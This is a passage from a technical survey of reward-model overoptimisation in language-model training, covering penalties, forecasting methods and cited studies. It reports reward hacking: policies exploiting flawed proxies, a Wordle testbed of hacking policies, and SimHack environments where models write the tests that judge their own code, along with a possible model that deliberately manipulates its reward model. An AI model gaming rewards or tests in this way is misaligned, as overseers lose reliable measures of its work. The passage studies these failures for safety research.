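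The labels also come too late to predict the result of training. They can support a short-range forecast if each round changes the policy only slightly. If no response becomes more than twice as likely in a round, the average error at most doubles, and fourteen such rounds allow a total density ratio of over 10,000. If no error can exceed 1 and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the average error stays below 0.1 in every round, about 110 labels per round are enough, provided none reveals an error. That is roughly 1,600 labels in all, compared with 300,000 for a single test before best-of-10,000. But the limit on each round is tight for text, because doubling the probability of a 500-token response raises each token's probability by an average of only 0.14%. Correcting any error that the labels reveal also changes the reward model, and therefore how the policy changes next.

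## Does keeping the policy near the covered data close the gap?

Instead of relabelling to extend the data to the policy's responses, developers can keep the policy near the data already covered, so that the errors measured offline remain the ones that matter. They can do this by lowering the scores of poorly covered responses, penalising large density ratios, or limiting how hard the optimiser searches.

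### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

Jiang and Xie introduce pessimism with a choice between three options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm has an unknown average reward, and the data set holds some past results for each. With illustrative numbers:

| Arm | True average | Estimate | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10–1.00 |
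| 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67–0.77 |

Arm 2 has only a few results, and they happened to be good. Choosing the arm with the highest estimate means choosing arm 2 and losing 0.60. A pessimist chooses the arm whose range has the highest lower end, which is arm 3, and loses 0.10.

The chosen arm's true average is at least the bottom of its range, which is no lower than the bottom of the best arm's range. The loss is therefore at most the distance from the best arm's true average to the bottom of its range, here 0.20. Arm 2's wide range does not affect this limit. If the best arm has hardly any data, the same argument limits the loss relative to any other good arm.

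All-policy coverage means that the density ratio stays below some modest limit for every policy the optimiser might choose. Single-policy coverage requires this only for one good policy that we want to compete with. Jiang and Xie's regret bound without pessimism contains the largest density ratio of any candidate policy, while their bound with pessimism contains only the ratio of the comparison policy. The largest ratio can be far larger than the comparison policy's. For example, if a task has two choices at each of 20 steps and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are about a million paths. A data set can easily cover one good path, but at least one other path will have a density ratio of a million or more.

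In such long tasks, their pessimistic method keeps every value function consistent with the data and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it.

The guarantee fails if the ranges do not contain the true values. Ranges narrow as labels accumulate, even when the labels are biased, so this kind of pessimism protects against sparse data but not biased labels.

### Penalising the density ratio

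Developers of language models rarely compute such ranges. They usually penalise the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas the chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself. A response with a density ratio of 10,000 counts as 9.2 in the KL average and as 10,000 in the chi-squared average.

Huang and colleagues give the policy that maximises the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence:

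π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

The number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio grows linearly with the reward, but exponentially under a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the density ratio cannot exceed 21, compared with 485 million under a KL penalty.

The table shows how several restrictions work on two prompts. The first is the earlier prompt, where a flawed answer appears 1 time in 10,000. The second has two equally common answers, which the reward model correctly scores at 0.5 and 0.6.

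| Restriction | Flawed answer (starts at 0.01%) | Better common answer (starts at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 69% | 88% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.12% | 62% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.11% | 100% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 100% |

A KL penalty strong enough to suppress the flawed answer also prevents much of the improvement on the second prompt. The chi-squared penalty allows large changes among common answers but only small ones among rare answers. It still fails if it is too weak, and at β = 0.0001 the flawed answer reaches 50%.

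The guarantees differ in the same way. The chi-squared bound given earlier needs only the root mean squared error, while the KL bound, which comes from Pinsker's inequality, needs a limit on the largest error. If no error exceeds 1, a policy k nats from the starting model has an average error at most √(k/2) higher than the starting model's. This allows an increase of 0.1 at 0.02 nats. From 2 nats onwards it allows an increase of 1 or more, which guarantees nothing because no error exceeds 1 anyway.

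### Heavy-tailed errors

Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap only if the size of the errors is limited. Without that limit, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero.

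The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a threshold t, and let q be the starting model's probability of scoring above it.
2. Raise the total probability of these responses from q to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities.
3. Each of them scores more than t, so together they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

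Suppose a response drawn from the coverage distribution has a 1/t³ chance of a proxy reward above t. A policy can average more than 10 by giving responses that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, with a KL divergence from the coverage distribution of 0.15 nats. It can also do so by giving responses that score above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the scores instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, any policy averaging 10 would have a divergence of at least 6.7 nats.

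The extreme responses are so rare that the average true reward barely changes, provided the true reward is not also heavy-tailed. Nearly all of the proxy gain is therefore error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law. Changing the KL penalty's weight β does not help, because the penalised reward has no maximum at any β.

A chi-squared penalty works better in this example, because the policy with t = 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In general, a policy can raise the mean of any reward by at most √χ² times that reward's standard deviation under the starting model. But if the reward's tail is heavy enough, the standard deviation is infinite, so the bound no longer limits the gain. If q = 1/t^1.5, for example, the chi-squared divergence of the same construction also shrinks to zero as t grows.

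There is little evidence that real reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

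A reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so strictly speaking it cannot be heavy-tailed. In practice, an optimiser could still exploit very large scores if they are probable enough, and neither samples of this size nor one search method can rule that out. Results from two models from before mid-2024 are also weak evidence about later ones.

Light tails do not guarantee a gain in true reward either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and if it and the error are independent and light-tailed. They doubt that independence holds in practice, since Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation in ordinary reward models. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies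 between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Responses with extremely high proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so selecting them does not raise the true reward, even though the proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward.

Developers can clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes heavy tails. But a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

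### From a measured correlation to a guaranteed improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues show how strong a chi-squared penalty should be. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and σ the proxy's standard deviation there. Maximising their lower bound on true improvement, which an earlier section stated, is the same as maximising

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

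The proof measures both rewards in standard deviations from their starting averages, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − ρ² under the starting policy, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can rise under another policy. The required penalty coefficient falls as the proxy improves, from 0.70σ at ρ = 0.72 to 0.14σ at ρ = 0.99.

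In the earlier example of three answers to a factual question, ρ is 0.72. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives the brief, correct answer 93% of the time and gives the false one 7% of the time. The theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.89, and the actual average is 0.93, up from 0.80. The policy in the earlier table, trained without this penalty, scored less than 0.1.

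However, the evaluator must know ρ. The starting model gives the false answer 1% of the time, so a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the measured correlation would be exactly 1, the penalty would vanish, and the optimal policy would always give the false answer.

The bound may also be too conservative to guarantee any improvement. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards, but the lower bound is at most zero for every policy.

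In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effectiveness depends on what it compares. Language-model training compares the action probabilities of the optimised and reference policies, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their simulation of insulin dosing, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Their alternative penalty compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. Nobody can calculate this directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

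They tested both approaches in the five settings described earlier. The table gives median true rewards over five runs at each method's best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
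| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. Penalties on actions alone gave essentially no improvement over the starting policy in the pandemic and insulin settings, while penalties on both states and actions improved on it in every setting. The two kinds are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response. In that setting, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between the KL runs. These results are somewhat optimistic, because finding the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which developers don't have.

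### Separating search from restraint

Capping n in best-of-n limits every density ratio to n, but the same n must suit every prompt. Suppose that on one prompt, one sample in 100 is a flawed answer with a top score, while on another, one sample in 1,000 is the only excellent answer. Best-of-1,000 finds the excellent answer 63% of the time, but it almost always returns a flawed answer to the first prompt. Best-of-10 returns a flawed answer to the first prompt only 10% of the time, but it finds the excellent answer to the second only 1% of the time.

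Huang and colleagues prove that this double role of n has a cost. Let ε be the root mean squared error on the starting model's responses, and C the average density ratio of the good policy we hope to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are

best-of-n with the best choice of n: (C × ε²)^(1/3)

sampling from the chi-squared policy: (C × ε²)^(1/2)

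With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.10 and 0.03. The second matches the lower limit for every selection method. Best-of-n does as well if the good policy's largest density ratio is also small, so the methods differ most when a good policy makes a few rare responses much more likely.

Their algorithm draws N responses and uses the scores to estimate λ. It then accepts each candidate in turn with probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − λ) and returns the first one accepted. Extra draws make the sampling more accurate without pushing it towards the top score, so the guarantee still holds as N grows. About 1/β draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas approximating a KL-penalised policy this way can take exp(1/β).

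The experiments only partly support the theory. With Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. Across three sets of tasks and all four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also favoured the pessimistic method, because the team chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. Huang and colleagues suspect that the difference between the methods was small because answers were either right or wrong, which makes the ideal policy's average and largest density ratios equal.

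### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for instance on different random samples of the same comparisons. Their scores tend to be similar where data are plentiful but often differ where data are thin. A developer can maximise the lowest score in the group, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The lowest score is an overestimate only if every model overrates the response.

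Penalising disagreement between reward models depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases. But if they all learned from raters who liked long answers, the chance that all five overrate it could be close to 10%, and there would be no disagreement to penalise.

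Another approach lowers suspicious scores during training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, adjust a finished reward model to minimise

(average reward of best-of-n − average reward of reference responses) + β × loss on human comparisons

At each step, best-of-n finds responses that the current reward model scores highly, and the first term lowers their scores. The second term counteracts this where the human comparisons support a high score. In a summarisation task, best-of-n with the adjusted model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. Running PPO on the adjusted model without a KL penalty produced a policy that moved far from the data but generally performed at least as well as policies from methods that penalise distance. Distance from the data is therefore not harmful in itself, and a KL penalty can exclude good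 policies. The proof behind the method still requires the data to cover the policy it is compared against. The method would also fail if the comparisons were biased, because the second term would keep scores high wherever those comparisons supported them.

### Can caution in one stage harm the next?

Developers often train a policy offline first and then optimise it online against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline stage makes the online stage less safe, contrary to what one would expect.

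They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the original model. They then optimised each version on GSM8K problems against a proxy reward, the average score of three small reward models, and tracked the share of correct answers. To measure damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy each by its initial value, subtracted the second ratio from the first, and added up the positive differences over training.

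| β in offline training | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with p below 0.05. But with only three values, a random order would produce the same correlation one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

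The measure is fragile too. The gap between the two quantities was mostly negative, meaning accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to its starting value. The gap reached −3 million at the lowest β, most likely because the first measured accuracy in that run was zero, which would make the formula divide by roughly 0.0000001. If so, the damage scores reflect the first measurement more than they reflect reward hacking.

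The online KL penalty also increased with β, so the three runs differed in both stages, and the result does not isolate the effect of the offline stage.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that cautious training narrows the range of the policy's responses, which then exposes the reward models' weaknesses. Their measurements offer little support for this. The entropy of the policy's word choices, which measures their variety, was nearly the same at all three values of β, and their derivation implies that entropy rises with β. The responses at higher β were also closer to the reward models' training data.

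One setup with three runs is weak evidence for the paradox. Even so, a cautious first stage doesn't guarantee that the second will stay near the data, because a penalty on distance from the new checkpoint no longer limits the total distance from the data.

### What restriction rules out

The inequality that limits a policy's losses also limits its gains. A policy can raise the true reward by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the starting model, where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from that model. For the earlier one-in-10,000 excellent answer, the standard deviation is 0.005, so gaining 0.25 requires a divergence of about 2,500. If the rare answer is flawed instead, the same divergence is enough to lose 0.25. A penalty on the density ratio treats the two answers the same way because they are equally rare.

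Keeping the policy near the covered data sacrifices more true reward when the good policies are far from that data. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin setting, training on the true reward reached −43.4, and the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the possible improvement. In the pandemic setting, training on the true reward reached −2.65, while the best penalty reached only −10.24, about a fifth of the possible improvement. Part of that shortfall may come from the proxy, which leaves out the political cost of some decisions.

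## Can results under weak optimisation forecast strong optimisation?

Keeping the policy close to the covered data gives up true reward, so developers want to know how far they can optimise before doing harm. The easiest way to find out would be to measure true reward under weak optimisation and extrapolate.

### Two curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues found trends regular enough to try this. They optimised against proxies for a simulated true reward, the "gold" model described earlier, and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

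best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. More training comparisons also helped, but the coefficients did not change as regularly with the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

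Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still fitted when they later ran up to 60,000. However, the extra draws raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen whole runs when they chose the formula.

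A curve for best-of-n doesn't forecast the results of reinforcement learning, or vice versa, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence; it only made the policy stop earlier along the same curve.

### How a small error moves the peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/(2β). The true reward there is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the true reward is βd. The table uses illustrative coefficients and changes β by 10% in each direction.

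| Method | β | KL divergence at peak (nats) | Draws at peak | True reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, α = 0.8 | 0.165 | 5.9 | 970 | 0.97 |
| Best-of-n, α = 0.8 | 0.150 | 7.1 | 3,300 | 1.07 |
| Best-of-n, α = 0.8 | 0.135 | 8.8 | 17,700 | 1.19 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.6 | 0.22 | 32 | – | 1.24 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | – | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.6 | 0.18 | 106 | – | 1.86 |

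It is hard to estimate β from results under weak optimisation. At best-of-10, the predicted gold scores for β = 0.150 and β = 0.135 differ by only 0.02 standard deviations.

A developer who misplaces the peak loses fairly little true reward, because the curves are flat there. If β is really 0.20 and the developer trains to 106 nats instead of 55, the true reward is 1.37 instead of 1.48. An error in β matters much more for forecasts far beyond the peak. At 403 nats, the curve with β = 0.18 predicts a true reward of 1.2, while the curve with β = 0.20 has fallen to zero.

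The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, so a forecast of the average can be accurate even when optimisation goes badly wrong on individual prompts. On one riddle about something full of holes that holds water, best-of-10 returned a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a tornado, which the proxy scored higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

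### What later work adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing trend in the amount of data. In their theoretical model, response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy may move K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality, and it learns about quality only from M comparisons. Its gain in true reward is then at most

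σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of N normal values lies at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

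The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy's peak was the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and a line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain there, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

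This supports the initial rise with √KL but not the later fall. The theory assumes the best possible use of the comparisons, which would make the true reward level off instead of declining. The experiments measured only the peak, and Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or use human preferences.

The true reward falls less regularly than the 2022 curves suggest. In the best-of-n experiments by Wen and colleagues, whether it eventually fell depended largely on which reward model supplied it. Developers would therefore have to refit the coefficients for each reward model, and might need a different formula.

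### What a clean test sample rules out

Another approach is to forecast how often a particular failure will occur. If m samples contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/m. At a failure rate of p, the chance that all m samples pass is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

This assurance can weaken quickly under best-of-n, and almost none remains once n is as large as the test sample. If the reward model gives the failure its top score, best-of-n returns it with a probability of up to 1 − (1 − 3/m)ⁿ. After 10,000 test samples without a failure, this limit is 3% for best-of-100, 26% for best-of-1,000 and 95% for best-of-10,000.

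### Estimating rates too low to observe

Importance sampling can measure a low failure rate with far fewer samples than plain sampling. The evaluator draws from a different distribution that makes the failure common, then weights each sample by its original probability divided by its new one. Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the new distribution raises that to 1 in 10. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. A thousand draws contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to produce as many failures.

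Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how likely a random input is to make a particular token a model's top choice. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used 4.3 billion samples to establish that the probability lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

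Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that favoured the token. A third split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A fourth fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. The normal fit was only slightly more accurate than guessing a constant.

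The best methods rest on assumptions that can fail. Importance sampling must find inputs that cause the event, which may be infeasible. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model computes a cryptographic hash, so nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, although the output's probability is easy to estimate. Recombination fails if the two parts of the activations are dependent. The tests covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent.

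*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches the event in stages, so that a probability of one in a billion becomes the product of nine steps of one in ten. It beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more. An evaluator worried about a disastrous failure might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

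### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that had not appeared in any test output. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's answer would contain the unwanted behaviour, then studied how the highest such probability grows with the number of prompts.

Each prompt has some probability of causing the behaviour, and only one prompt in n has a probability above Q(n). The method assumes that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, at least for large n. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives Q(100) = 0.03% and Q(1,000) = 1.8%. As n grows tenfold, −ln Q halves from about 8 to 4. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, Q(10,000) is 14% and Q(100,000) is 37%. No prompt in the test was likely to cause the behaviour, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include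 one that often does.

The power law comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues fitted it to the ten highest-risk prompts in each test. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly for requests about dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

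The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the riskiest prompt in a deployment is partly a matter of chance.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test prompts already belong to the tail that determines risk at deployment. If one prompt in a million contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the behaviour, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary prompts provide no information about that risk. The method also assumes that the language model stays the same. This is true for best-of-n, but policy gradient training changes the probabilities that the method extrapolates.

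### Reweighting logged responses

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy's behaviour to estimate what a new policy would earn. It multiplies the true reward of each recorded response by an importance weight, which equals the response's density ratio, and averages the results.

In the earlier example of three answers to a factual question, 1,000 answers from the model before training would typically look like this:

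| Response | Recorded answers | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 600 | 0.083 | 5% |
| Vague | 390 | 0.128 | 5% |
| Long, confident and false | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The estimated true reward is 0.075, which is exactly right. However, it depends almost entirely on ten answers. The effective sample size measures this concentration:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

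The effective sample size equals the full sample size when all the weights are equal. Here it is about 12 out of 1,000. For a large sample of size m, it is close to m/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so it estimates the same quantity that appears in the bounds on average error.

The effective sample size can be high even when the record is missing most of the new policy's behaviour. Suppose a record of 100 answers happens to contain no false ones. The weights are then all small and similar, so the effective sample size is about 95. If the evaluator divides by the sum of the weights, as is common, the estimated true reward is 0.75, ten times too high. The warning sign is the average weight, which is only 0.10 when it should be close to 1.

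The evaluator needs the new policy's probabilities but doesn't always have to train the policy to get them. For the optimum under a KL penalty, each response's weight is proportional to exp(proxy reward/β). Aouad and colleagues used this to simulate such optima by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt, and the peak true reward followed the same trend as for best-of-n. But even if a single response gets all the weight, the reweighted sample is only ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the starting model, whereas the first round's true reward in the relabelling experiment described earlier collapsed at around 200 nats.

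### Seven policies playing Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), a blog post from August, examined whether a collapse in effective sample size can reveal reward hacking, where a policy raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. The policies were versions of a half-billion-parameter language model that played Wordle with 156 possible words. The true reward favoured solving the game quickly. The proxy gave more credit for correct letters in the wrong place than in the right place.

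The researcher recorded 2,000 games by one policy, which chose a random word 15% of the time so that every word remained possible. Before looking at the results, the researcher decided to trust an estimate only if the effective sample size was above 5% of the number of recorded games. The table compares each policy's estimated proxy reward with the proxy reward it earned in play.

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated proxy reward | Actual proxy reward |
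|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 64% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy without hacking it | 48% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse on both rewards | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better on both rewards | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solved more games | 0% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | 0% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The three estimates above the threshold were accurate to within about 0.015. Below it, some estimates were accurate and one was badly wrong, and the evaluator could not have identified the wrong one without playing the games.

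All three hackers had an effective sample size of almost zero, but this did not distinguish them from the genuinely better policy, which also fell below the threshold. A policy that had become worse stayed above it. The effective sample size shows how far a policy has moved from the recorded behaviour, and both improvement and hacking can move it a long way.

A second measure also separated the groups in this experiment. It was the share of a policy's moves that the recorded policy would make only when exploring at random. This share was at most 5% for the harmless and better policies, 12% for the worse one and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The measure could fail on kinds of policy the researcher didn't build, such as a hacker that exploits familiar moves or a good policy that prefers unfamiliar ones.

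In a stricter test, the researcher compared one hacker with a harmless policy whose weights varied by a similar amount. None of six measures, including effective sample size, met the criterion set in advance for detecting hacking specifically. The evidence is also narrow, because the estimates used a single random seed and the study tested only one flawed proxy. All the hackers learned from a scripted teacher, because seven attempts to produce a hacker through reinforcement learning had failed.

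### When the strategy changes abruptly

Forecasts are least reliable when a new behaviour replaces an old one. Suppose a flawed response starts with probability p and the reward model overrates it. Under a KL penalty, its probability reaches 50% at some penalty strength β*. At a penalty c times as strong, its odds are p^(1 − 1/c).

| Penalty strength | Flaw that starts at 1 in 10,000 | Flaw that starts at 1 in a trillion |
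|---|---|---|
| 2 × β* | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1.25 × β* | 14% | 0.4% |
| β* | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 × β* | 91% | 99.9% |

Rarer flaws take over more abruptly as optimisation gets stronger. At twice the critical penalty, an evaluator would need about three million labelled responses for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer flaw at least once. A curve fitted to results at that strength of optimisation or weaker would be practically the same whether or not the flaw existed. This is the earlier four-premise argument applied to untested strengths of optimisation instead of unsampled responses.

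Gao and colleagues' curves contain no such jump. Averaging over many prompts may smooth out takeovers that happen at different optimisation strengths on different prompts, but a strategy that works on every prompt could take over on all of them at once. Gao and colleagues warned that a policy able to deliberately manipulate its reward model might cause such an abrupt change and break their trends.

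An abrupt change can still be predictable if similar changes have been observed before. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when reward hacking would take over in training on programming problems. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of sampled answers were hacks. The environments had known loopholes, such as letting the model write the test function that judged its own code.

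The starting rate of hacking did not determine when onset occurred, and a policy that hacked more often at first could reach onset later. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem, and it varied between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or another failure on each problem. It learns from earlier training runs how reinforcing an answer to one problem changes the answers to others.

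The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to forecast eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11% on average. Estimates from five actual runs of each set-up had an error of 24%, because individual runs varied so much. The simulator also ranked the set-ups well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onset.

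These forecasts used more than results under weak optimisation. The simulator learned how hacking spreads from complete training runs on the same pool of problems, and a detector had already labelled every hack. A larger model might find a loophole that the smaller one never used. If the detector missed it, the simulator would count the hack as a correct answer or an ordinary failure and could not forecast its spread.
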